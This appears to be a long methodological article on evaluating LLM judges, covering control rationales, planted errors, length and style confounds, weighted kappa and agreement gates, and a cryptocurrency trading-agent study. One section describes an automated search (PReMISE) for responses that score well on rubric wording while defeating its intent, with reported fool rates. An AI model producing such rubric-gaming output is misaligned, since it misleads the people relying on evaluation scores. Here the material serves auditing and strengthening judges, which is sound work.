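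Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of polish, a tester could have a model turn a polished text into a plain one and then turn the plain text back into a polished one. The tester would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. If the model corrects typos every time, neither rewrite has any. Reber and colleagues prove that unwanted changes cancel out on average under two assumptions. The changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute under test. The second assumption could fail if a tester used rewrites to plant errors, because tidier wording might raise the score of a wrong text more than that of a correct one. Rewriting twice also makes it more likely that the model will alter a figure, so someone still has to check the facts.

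Correct and wrong versions in the same style should be about equally long, or a judge could tell them apart by length. Liu and colleagues came close with their detailed maths answers, which average 500 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) when correct and 504 when wrong. Their detailed factual answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a judge that favoured longer answers would lean towards the wrong ones. Limiting length in one direction doesn't solve the problem. RewardBench, another test collection for reward models, limited the length of the better answers so that a preference for long answers would not help, but Chen and colleagues found that picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

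Rich versions are usually longer than plain ones, so the style effect in the Company A item combines length with formality. A third style, such as a chatty text as long as the rich one, could separate them. Liu and colleagues used three styles: a short answer, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and lists. Their two detailed styles still differ in length, with the correct maths answers averaging 500 tokens in plain text and 720 with formatting.

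A score is easiest to interpret when the text has only one planted error, because with several, a lower score would not show which of them the judge had detected. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat in which the wrong answer differs from the correct one only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the two almost equally, giving the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The kind of error should still vary across the set, because a judge that detects a misstated holding may miss a forgotten limit.

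Rich texts may also repeat the rubric's words, such as "constraint" or "exposure". If only the rich versions do this, the style effect will include any score increase from repeating them. The tester can keep these words out of all four versions, or add the same sentence of rubric language to a correct text and a wrong one and measure its effect separately.

The same author should write the correct and wrong versions of a rationale. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier test collections that took the better answers from a strong model and the worse ones from a weak model, because a scorer could do well just by rewarding the strong model's style. They used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs. For harmful requests, however, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and another model wrote the harmful answers, so a scorer could still pick the better answer by style.

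Authorship can also get mixed up with style. If people write the plain texts and a model writes the rich ones, the style effect will include any preference the judge has for a model's writing. Human authors avoid a model's habits, but they have their own and take far longer to write hundreds of texts. A model can draft all four versions for people to check. Chang and colleagues note that LLM judges can favour their own output, so the drafting model should come from a different family from the judge.

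### Checking that an edit does what it should

The texts need careful checks, as a study of rubric-based judging shows. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of responses, with one response meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. After a "qualitative check" of the pairs, a second model judged them, and its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. The researchers acknowledge that badly constructed responses may have contributed to this low rate, so it may not reflect the judge's errors alone.

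Chen and colleagues divided the work to avoid this. One family of models edited sentences from scientific articles, a second family checked the edits, and models from other families acted as judges. The verdict in this study was whether a sentence claimed more than its evidence supported, and people decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict.

The checking model had to confirm that the two sentences gave the same facts, that only the intended aspect of the claim had changed, that neither sentence mentioned its source, and that both were equally formal. The length could change by at most 10%. These checks removed 24.2% of the edits, mostly because of length.

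Annotators then saw each pair in random order, along with the evidence. They did not know which sentence was the original or what kind of edit the model had made. They had to say which sentence, if either, claimed too much, or that they couldn't tell. They also had to say whether the facts matched and quote the words that went too far. The quotations made it possible to see what a disagreement was about, but the software that checked them rejected some correct answers because annotators had typed ordinary hyphens and quotation marks where the source used special ones.

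Three annotators independently labelled all 478 items. Their raw agreement was 0.852, meaning two annotators gave the same label about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any type of edit with agreement below 0.75. They used raw agreement because chance-corrected statistics can look poor when nearly every label is the same. For example, for edits that only made a sentence more formal, raw agreement was 0.976 but the chance-corrected figure was 0.324.

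Within the remaining types, an item stayed in if most annotators gave it the label the edit was meant to produce. This left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict, but only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. Almost all of the lost harmless edits belonged to two types that lengthened sentences and fell below the agreement threshold. One added a clause restating something the sentence had already named (agreement 0.404), and the other padded the sentence with extra words (0.689).

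The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look empty but add claims that aren't in the evidence. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that one version claimed too much for 67.4% of the sentences. Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times without fixing this. They then wrote a program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list, and the figure fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

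The filter didn't make the annotators agree more, because they also disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes the claim. One edit, for instance, added "the artificially designed particles" after "aerosols". One annotator thought such descriptions changed the claim in 32 of the 46 new sentences, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions hadn't covered this question, so Chen and colleagues left out both types of edit instead of deciding it afterwards.

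These failures matter for rich rationales, which nearly always need extra words. A tester can make a similar list of banned phrases for each dimension. The list for constraint awareness might include "comfortably" and "ample room", and the list for uncertainty handling would need to include every hedge.

Letting a model decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict would cost less, but the test set would then keep only the errors that models already detect, making judges look more sensitive than they are. Chen and colleagues found this problem in an earlier version of their procedure, in which an edit passed only if the checking model judged that the new sentence made a stronger claim. The model rejected all 12 verified edits that had made a claim more certain. Each time, it identified the change but classed it as unimportant.

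For numeric items, a program can check the calculation. People still have to confirm that the plain-correct version meets the anchor for a high score and that the rich version adds nothing relevant. They can do this blind, by reading one version at a time beside the account and the anchors.

### Texts that satisfy the wording but not the intent

A tester can also start from the rubric and look for texts that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) automated this search as part of a method for auditing general-purpose rubrics. For each criterion, one model read the wording and made 500 attempts to write a response that would score well while violating the criterion's intent. For example, if the criterion required claims based on evidence, the response might add citations and technical terms to claims that had no basis. A second model scored the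 responses out of 10. A third, the verifier, labelled each response that scored at least 7 as either exploiting the criterion or genuine.

The Verified Fool Rate combines the two results:

Verified Fool Rate = (responses that score at least 7 and get the label "exploiting") / (all attempts)

The rate averaged 46.4% for the rubrics that Roy and colleagues derived from human preferences, and fell to 36.0% after they revised the criteria.

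High agreement between judges did not mean that a rubric was hard to exploit. Of the six rubric sources, the one with the lowest agreement (0.32, where 1 is perfect) also had the lowest fool rate, at 30%. Another had agreement of 0.56 and a fool rate of 52%. The comparison is a little unfair because the first source's criteria were so narrow that they applied to only about 3% of prompts, which left the attacking model little to exploit.

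Roy and colleagues also found that concrete criteria tended to be easier to exploit than vague ones, and suggest that precise wording gives an attacker a precise target. This complicates the advice to write numeric anchors. An anchor that requires written-out arithmetic is clearer than "considers constraints", but the wrong texts about Company A also include written-out arithmetic, so the anchor must also require the figures to match the account.

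To check the verifier, three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from the attacking model and 17 ordinary ones. They judged six of the 25 attacks to be good responses. A tester who assumed that every attack was a bad response would have counted those six high scores as failures of the judge. The verifier flagged 22 of the 42 responses, and people agreed with 16 of those flags, a precision of 72.7%. It missed three of the 19 responses that people considered exploiting, a recall of 84.2%. It flagged slightly more responses than people did, so the fool rates may be somewhat too high, although 42 responses are too few to say by how much.

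Most of the six false alarms were technically correct responses in a suspicious style, possibly because the verifier's instructions list elaborate formatting and excessive formality among the signs of exploitation. Roy and colleagues describe the verifier as blind to the judge's score, but the prompt they print includes the information that the response scored at least 7. A verifier like this is a poor choice for sorting control rationales, since it could label a rich-correct text as exploiting just because the text is rich.

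### How faulty controls distort the results

If a plain-correct text leaves out something the anchor requires, it deserves a lower score, and the judge will seem more biased towards polish than it is. If the omission rightly lowers that text's score by one point, the measured style effect is half a point too high and the substance effect is half a point too low. If both plain versions have the same omission and each loses a point, the style effect is a full point too high and the substance effect is unchanged.

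This fault is likely when a writer makes the plain version by summarising. Liu and colleagues made their short answers this way, and the correct factual answers shrank from an average of 351 tokens to 40, so some content must have been lost. Chang and colleagues wrote correct rationales of at most 60 tokens that had to cite at least three features and contain no hedging. A text could meet those requirements without covering cash, position size and leverage, and the lack of hedging could rightly cost it points for uncertainty handling. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate a preference for style from a preference for texts that cover everything in the anchors.

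If a "wrong" text is partly right, it deserves some of the points it gets, so the substance effect and R both come out too low and the judge looks less sensitive than it is. The six good responses from the attacking model in *PReMISE* are one example, and the harmless version of the Company A error would be another. If only the rich-wrong text is partly right, for example because its extra sentences include a valid warning, the style effect also comes out too high. Padding that adds a claim causes a similar error in S, because a judge that rightly changes its verdict is counted as unstable.

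Artefacts of the writing process can bias the results in either direction. If an artefact correlates with correctness, the measured substance effect will be too large, because the judge can tell the texts apart without checking the limit. In the Company A item, for instance, the wrong texts recommend the larger purchase. If every item followed this pattern, a judge could do well just by giving lower scores to texts that recommend larger purchases. An artefact that appears equally in all four versions, such as phrases the writing model overuses, cancels out of the differences if it adds the same amount to every score. It still distorts comparisons with ordinary rationales, because the judge may score the controls higher or lower for it. If the artefact pushes most scores close to the top of the scale, both effects will look too small.

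The surface predictors that Chen and colleagues used to test public label sets can help find artefacts that correlate with correctness. The tester trains a simple classifier to separate correct texts from wrong ones using only length, punctuation and short sequences of letters, without the account details. All versions of an item must stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier may just recognise the item. If the classifier does better than chance on new items, the texts contain a clue that has nothing to do with the limit. In one collection, whose labels depended entirely on how each text had been produced, such a classifier picked the right text in 99.6% of pairs. For the pairs that Liu and colleagues built, its accuracy was only 54.7%. A result near 50% is reassuring but doesn't rule out clues too subtle for a simple classifier.

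With numeric items, the tester can remove clues of this kind altogether by changing the account and keeping the text the same. "The new holding would be 9% of equity, within the limit" is correct if the limit is 10% and wrong if it is 8%. If every text appears once with each limit, no classifier given only the text can exceed 50% accuracy.

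## Checking whether judges agree on each dimension

The tester can have several judges score the texts. It is worth checking whether the judges agree on the dimension before comparing average scores for plain and rich texts. If one judge gives high scores for constraint awareness to the same texts that another scores low, the result depends on which judge the tester picked. Agreement alone doesn't show that the judges measure the construct, since they may rely on the same shortcut.

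### Weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from both judges. On a five-point scale, this measure treats a 5 and a 4 as no closer than a 5 and a 1, and it also counts matches that happen by chance. If two judges each gave a 5 to 90% of texts at random, both would give a 5 to 81% of them.

Weighted kappa deals with both problems. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend it, or a similar measure, for rubric scores from 1 to 5. It compares the judges' actual disagreement with the disagreement they would have if each kept its own mix of scores but assigned them to texts at random:

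κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement on one text is usually the squared distance between the two scores, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points counts as 16. The observed disagreement is the average over all texts. To get the disagreement expected by chance, the tester pairs every score from one judge with every score from the other and averages the squared distances. Kappa is 1 if the judges always match, 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative if they agree less than that.

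If every disagreement counts the same, this reduces to ordinary kappa, (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The effect of correcting for chance is easy to overstate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human votes in MT-Bench and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They write that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48 because a third of the matches would happen by chance. But if chance agreement is one third, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

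Squaring the distances is a choice. Warrens notes that the weights are in general arbitrary, and with linear weights a four-point gap would count only four times as much as a one-point gap. One argument for squares is that the result can be read as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. Some algebra shows what this implies. If the judges' average scores are m₁ and m₂, their variances are v₁ and v₂, and D is the observed disagreement, then:

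κ = 1 − D / (v₁ + v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²)

The variances are in the denominator, so the same amount of disagreement gives a higher kappa when the scores are more spread out.

### How the range of scores changes kappa

Three invented examples show how large this effect can be.

(a) Two judges score 100 ordinary texts. They agree on a 5 for 80 texts and a 4 for 2 texts. On 9 texts the first judge gives a 5 and the second a 4, and on the remaining 9 the scores are reversed. The judges match on 82% of the texts and differ by one point on the other 18%, so the observed disagreement is 0.18. Each judge gives a 5 to 89% of the texts and a 4 to 11%, so by chance they would differ by a point on 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 19.6% of them. Kappa is 1 − 0.18/0.196, or about 0.08.

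(b) The judges again differ by one point on 18 of 100 texts, but now each judge uses each of the five scores, 1 to 5, for 20 texts. Each judge's scores have a variance of 2, so the disagreement expected by chance is 4. Kappa is 1 − 0.18/4, or about 0.95.

(c) The tester scales the first example up to 1,000 texts, which leaves kappa at 0.08. Adding 100 control rationales so bad that both judges give each a 1 raises kappa to about 0.94.

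| Texts | Exact matches | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 100 texts with scores of 4 or 5 | 82% | 0.18 | 0.196 | 0.08 |
| (b) 100 texts spread evenly from 1 to 5 | 82% | 0.18 | 4.00 | 0.95 |
| (c) 1,000 texts like those in (a), plus 100 controls | 84% | 0.16 | 2.68 | 0.94 |

The judges treated ordinary texts the same way in (a) and (c). Kappa rose because they agree that the controls are much worse than everything else. To measure how well judges agree on ordinary rationales, testers should leave the controls out of the calculation and report agreement on the controls separately if it matters. They should also report the range of scores with every kappa, ideally as a count of how often each judge gave each score.

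Researchers call the result in (a) the kappa paradox, and it is common in practice. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports an extreme case. For the quality "summary form", exact agreement was 78.6% and no scores differed by more than a point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa was 0.00 for both. The second zero must be a convention, because the formula gives 0/0 when every score is identical. Elsewhere in the same study, raters who never differed by more than one level had a weighted kappa of 0.912.

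Some papers therefore replace kappa. For test sets in which most items have the same expected answer, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, which subtracts much less for chance than kappa does when one score dominates. AC1 would be about 0.8 in example (a). Other papers, such as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), keep kappa and report raw agreement beside it.

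Keeping both is better for rubric scores, because the low kappa in (a) reflects a real disagreement about which texts are slightly worse, even though the judges agree that nearly all of them are good. The first judge gave 11 texts a 4, and the second judge gave a 4 to only 2 of those, barely more than the 1.2 expected by chance. A firm that wants to compare trading agents whose averages differ by half a point depends on those distinctions. However, a low kappa doesn't prove that the judges are bad, because the texts may be equally good, which would leave no differences for the judges to agree on.

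### Why each dimension needs its own figure

Weighted kappa compares two judges. With three judges, Chang and colleagues calculate it for each pair and take the average:

κ̄ = (κ₁₂ + κ₁₃ + κ₂₃) / 3

They describe this as a convention for summarising the pairs, not a new coefficient. An average can hide one judge who disagrees with the rest. Pairs at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have the same average as three pairs at 0.5, but replacing one judge would probably help only in the first case. The agreement for each pair is therefore worth publishing as well. *RECOM* (2026), in which three judges scored 10,000 answers to questions from Reddit, reports it for each dimension. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 for relevance and from 0.80 to 0.88 for faithfulness.

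Combining dimensions can also hide poor agreement on one of them. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two yes-or-no criteria. Texts meet the first 80% of the time, and agreement on it is excellent (kappa of 0.9). They meet the second only 5% of the time, and agreement on it is poor (0.2). Pooling all the verdicts into one list gives a kappa near 0.85 by their estimate, and nearer 0.89 if both raters say yes equally often, although the two kappas average only 0.55. Pooling raises kappa for the same reason that adding controls does. Both raters usually say yes to one criterion and no to the other, so the difference between the criteria counts as agreement about the texts.

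Calculating kappa on a text's total score can also hide low agreement on a single dimension. In Chang and colleagues' study, the judges had a kappa of 0.72 on the overall score but only 0.20 on constraint awareness.

### Repeatability, agreement and severity

Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores match when it scores the same text again, while agreement is how closely different judges' scores match. Norman and colleagues found that a judge can repeat itself almost perfectly and still have a serious bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeatability of the judges they tested, at 0.992 out of 1. But when it compared two answers, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, regardless of which answer was there.

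Severity is a judge's general tendency to score low or high. Suppose one judge spreads its scores evenly from 2 to 5 and another always scores exactly one point lower. They never give a text the same score, but they rank the texts identically, so the correlation between their scores is 1. Severity only partly affects weighted kappa, which is 1 − 1/(1.25 + 1.25 + 1), or 0.71. The kappa alone doesn't show that all of the disagreement comes from severity.

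Comparing an agreement coefficient with a rank correlation can show whether judges differ only in severity or also order the answers differently. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, had three judges score 200 answers for each measure. On noise sensitivity, one of the measures, agreement was only 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that works with any number of judges. The rank correlations were nearly the same as the alphas. They would have been much higher if the judges had differed only in severity, so the judges must also have ordered the answers differently.

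The most thorough study of severity is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit in which 12 LLM judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 scoring competition. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one that didn't score the English essays because its provider withdrew access to it. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before the main data collection. Since every judge scored the same ENEM essays, the judges' average scores on those essays can be compared directly.

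ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. But the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. These are five of the twelve:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
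| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Someone choosing a judge by correlation would pick Opus 4.6, one of the harshest. With a pass mark of 600, a judge's severity could decide whether many students pass. Of all the essays, 56% had human scores above that mark but failed under Nova Lite, another harsh judge.

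The human ENEM scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so nobody knows how far those scores are from a proper standard. That uncertainty affects how harsh each judge looks, but not the 219-point gap between judges. Trained raters scored the English essays. In each of four sets, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Some of that contrast arises because eleven judges will normally spread wider than two people. Sunkavalli makes a fairer comparison using standard deviations, and the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters. Paraphrasing the rubric left the judges' order from lenient to harsh much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56).

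If a judge scores every text lower by the same amount, the style and substance effects in a comparison of control rationales stay the same, because they are differences between that judge's own scores. On two of the four English sets, though, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. That pattern shrinks the differences between scores, including both effects. It was absent from the third set and reversed in the fourth, so a tester would have to check for it on each new set of texts.

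### What repeated calls can and cannot fix

Sunkavalli also measured how much a judge's score gains from repetition. The calculation compares the real variation between essays with the variation between repeated calls:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

Here k is the number of calls the tester averages. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature, which Sunkavalli had set at 0.7. At temperature 0, one judge gave the same scores every time. Temperature hardly affected severity, which moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

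The formula does not measure whether a score is correct. Differences between essays within a topic accounted for 57% of the variance in the ENEM scores. Differences in judges' severity accounted for 17%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14%, and variation between repeated calls for 8%. Averaging three calls cuts that 8% to less than 3% but does not reduce the other parts. The average is a more stable estimate of the score a judge tends to give an essay, including any consistent error in that score.

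Averaging three calls didn't bring the judges up to human accuracy either. Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error after averaging with the typical difference between the two trained raters. The best judge's error was smaller than that difference on one of the four English sets and larger on the other three.

Calibration reduces the error from severity. A tester has people score some of the texts, calculates the average difference between their scores and the judge's, and adjusts all the judge's scores by that amount. On ENEM, this reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with only 10 human-scored essays, and to 160 with 100. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. The audit also covers halo and the effects of new model versions.

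Using different judges can average out some of their individual opinions, but only where their errors differ. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models from six families make independent errors. It used questions with known answers and compared the models' mistakes, since even independent models should agree on correct answers. Pairs of models failed the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would predict, and they chose the same wrong option more often than independent models would. The more two models shared their mistakes, the more one tended to over-endorse the other's answers when judging them (a correlation of about 0.5). The study used multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so it doesn't show how often judges share errors on rubric scores, but it does show that a high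 kappa may partly reflect shared mistakes.

### Coefficients that describe the texts more than the judge

Educational testing has other reliability coefficients that need only one judge and no answer key. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they are easy to misread as measures of the judge's quality.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that a full answer would contain. Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each claim as present or absent, and its output was usable for 180 answers. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people taking it, with the claims as the items and the answers in place of the people. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct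 ones, so a value of 0.52 here is not evidence of a mediocre judge.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers vary. If some contain nearly all the claims and others hardly any, the answers rank consistently across claims and KR-20 is high. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the rate measured for Claude, and changed only how much the answers varied. KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. It was almost the same (0.451 and 0.457) for judges with error rates of 10% and 20%, because the second judge had a more varied set of answers.

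The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the judge's actual errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the claims look more consistent and raised the coefficient again.

Two other coefficients, the dependability index Φ(λ) and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's decisions were correct for 92.8% of the answers it scored. Φ(λ) was only 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts, because it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts. It estimates whether a pass would remain a pass under a different selection of checklist claims, which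 is useful to know for an exam but doesn't measure whether the judge is right.

Zhu draws two rules from this. A claim about a judge needs either known answers or some variation in the scorer, such as different judges or differently worded instructions. Any reliability ratio also needs a description of how much the texts vary. Weighted kappa between two judges satisfies the first rule but, as the examples above show, not the second.

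Zhu's data come from one judge and 13 questions, and 30 answers had no usable verdicts, so the data provide little evidence about how accurate judges are in general. The main argument follows from how the coefficients work, so it doesn't depend on these data.

Control rationales have known answers, so a tester can also report error rates directly. Zhu's judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing claims but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Counting errors by line shows which lines need rewriting, which an agreement coefficient cannot do.

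When texts have no known answers, Zhu suggests having the judge score them under several paraphrases of the instructions. This can reveal instability even in a judge that always gives the same scores under one wording. Zhu only simulated such a study, and the estimates varied widely with three paraphrases, so a real study would need more paraphrases.

### Setting an agreement gate

An agreement gate is a minimum level of agreement, fixed in advance, that a dimension must reach before anyone reports its scores as findings. Chang and colleagues used two kappa thresholds. At 0.4 or above, they allowed a claim about the dimension. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they reported only a problem with the judges or the anchors. Below 0.2, they would report no ranking.

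They call these boundaries operational, and other studies have chosen very different ones. *RECOM* requires 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each LLM judge's average kappa with that of human annotators, who averaged 0.801, and passes judges within one standard deviation of that. Those that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. This ties the gate to human performance, but also makes it easier to pass when the human annotators differ more from one another. A kappa of 0.6 would comfortably pass Chang and colleagues' gate but fail the one in *Judge's Verdict*.

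No kappa cut-off is correct for every study. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed the commonly used labels "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but they gave no evidence for the boundaries. Because kappa depends on the range of scores, a cut-off of 0.6 would fail the judges in example (a) and pass those in (b), although both pairs differ by a point equally often.

A tester can work out what a cut-off implies. Suppose a firm averages the scores of three judges who are about equally severe and whose errors are independent. A standard formula gives the expected correlation between that average and the average from another three judges like them. If each pair of judges has a kappa of 0.4, the correlation is 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67. With a kappa of 0.8, it is 0.92. A correlation of 0.67 might be enough to compare agents over hundreds of decisions but not to approve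 or reject a single trade. If the judges share errors, the scores are worse than these figures suggest.

The tester should include the gate, along with the equivalence limits, in the plan written before seeing any scores. The plan should also name the texts, the weights and the way of combining judges, since changing any of these can move kappa across the threshold.

Kappa is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a large-sample formula in 1969. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, again resampling whole texts with all their scores.

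Sometimes the interval includes the cut-off, as it did for constraint awareness in Chang and colleagues' study. The estimate was 0.2022, with an interval from 0.1792 to 0.2256, and the lower boundary was 0.2. Their preregistered rule used only the estimate, which put the dimension just inside the middle category. They disclosed that a rule based on the bottom of the interval would have put it in the lowest one. When they tried stricter boundaries of 0.5 and 0.25, the dimension also fell into the lowest category, because even the top of its interval was below 0.25. The overall score passed either way.

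Judging a dimension by its estimated kappa alone is simple, but a dimension near the threshold then passes or fails largely by chance. Requiring the whole interval to be above the threshold is safer but takes more texts. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and 100 texts give a kappa of 0.65, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.77. Raising the bottom of the interval to 0.6 would mean shrinking the margin from 0.12 to 0.05, which needs about 580 texts in total if the estimate stays the same.

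It is usually best to treat such a dimension like an inconclusive style effect and not report its scores as findings. The tester can then collect more texts, but should decide how many beforehand. Adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the dimension passes would let through dimensions that should fail.

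## The investment-rationale experiment: what it found and what it leaves undecided

The trading agents and the "constraint awareness" score in earlier sections come from *ValueBlindBench*, an experiment by Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Blossom AI, who also describe it in a paper called *ValueAlpha*. The experiment applied an agreement gate and two sets of control rationales to the same rubric. Its most striking result was that correct but terse rationales scored almost as badly as wrong ones. Chang and colleagues concluded that the judges severely penalise rationales shorter than about 60 tokens, but their own figures count against that explanation.

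### The agents, the texts and the judges

For each ordinary rationale, an AI agent received a portfolio, a set of limits and 60 one-minute summaries of cryptocurrency prices, then chose a few trades and wrote its reasons for them. Chang and colleagues removed dates and other clues to the period so that an agent couldn't remember what the market did next. They used five periods with different market conditions, including one after the models' training data ended. Average scores for that period were within 0.009 points of those for the earlier periods, so there is no sign that memory helped.

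The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-235B. Each made 50 decisions in each of five periods, which gave 1,000 ordinary rationales. Chang and colleagues added 50 rich-wrong controls, which were wordy, confident and wrong, and 50 plain-correct controls, which had at most 60 tokens, cited at least three features and contained no hedges.

The paper lists all three judges, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, as agents too, but Chang and colleagues mention only two such overlaps in their limitations. Scoring took 5,500 calls in total. Claude scored every text three times, and its scores were very consistent (0.987, where 1 means identical scores). The other two judges scored each text only once, so their repeatability is unknown.

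The rubric had six equally weighted dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues predicted that the rich-wrong texts would score in the bottom quarter of the range for ordinary texts. For the plain-correct texts, they specified how they would interpret each of the three outcomes described earlier. A score close to the ordinary average would mean the judges responded to substance, while a score more than 0.5 points below it would mean "verbosity bias". The plan thus attributed a large gap to verbosity bias in advance, although faulty controls could produce the same gap.

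### How far the judges agreed

Chang and colleagues averaged weighted kappa over the three pairs of judges:

| Dimension | Weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action coherence | 0.935 | 0.922 to 0.951 |
| Risk alignment | 0.883 | 0.873 to 0.895 |
| Uncertainty handling | 0.791 | 0.762 to 0.820 |
| Position sizing | 0.763 | 0.747 to 0.777 |
| Information use | 0.604 | 0.598 to 0.608 |
| Constraint awareness | 0.202 | 0.179 to 0.226 |
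| Overall score | 0.717 | 0.701 to 0.733 |

Five dimensions and the overall score passed the 0.4 threshold. Constraint awareness did not, so Chang and colleagues based no headline claims about the agents on it.

The narrow range of scores probably doesn't fully explain the low kappa here, although a narrow range can make kappa low even when judges rarely differ. GPT-5.5's constraint-awareness scores on a sample of 120 texts had a standard deviation of 0.60. If another judge's scores had the same average and spread, a kappa of 0.202 would mean an average squared disagreement of (1 − 0.202) × 2 × 0.60² = 0.57. Two judges would disagree that much if they differed by one point on 57% of the texts and agreed on the rest.

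The intervals are probably too narrow. Chang and colleagues bootstrapped by resampling whole market periods, which makes sense because decisions in the same period may resemble each other. But five periods allow only 126 different resamples, far too few for a trustworthy interval.

A more serious uncertainty is that Chang and colleagues don't say whether the agreement figures include the controls. Including these 100 very low-scoring texts can raise kappa a great deal. Suppose two judges gave each ordinary text a 4 or a 5 at random, but both gave every rich-wrong text a 1 and every plain-correct text a 2, which are close to the panel's average scores for those controls. Their kappa would be 0 on the ordinary texts but about 0.77 on all 1,100 texts, higher than the reported 0.717.

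The kappa of 0.20 for constraint awareness suggests that the controls may have been left out of the agreement calculation. Suppose they were included, and the judges scored them near 1.5 on this dimension and the ordinary texts around 4.35, as they did overall. Even if the two judges' scores for ordinary texts were completely unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.60, kappa would still be about 0.67. For it to fall to 0.20, the judges would have to differ greatly in severity or disagree about how the controls handled constraints.

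The overall scores give a weaker hint in the other direction. Half of the ordinary texts had panel averages between 4.33 and 4.61, with a median of 4.50, and Chang and colleagues rounded each judge's overall score to a whole number before calculating kappa. Scores of 4.45 and 4.55 therefore counted as a full point apart, which makes high agreement difficult on such texts. Still, the lowest quarter of ordinary texts must have averaged below 4 to bring the overall mean down to 4.35, and the judges may have agreed about which texts those were. The published figures don't show how well the judges agreed on the ordinary texts alone. Recalculating kappa without the controls would show this, and it needs no new judge calls.

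### How the agents ranked

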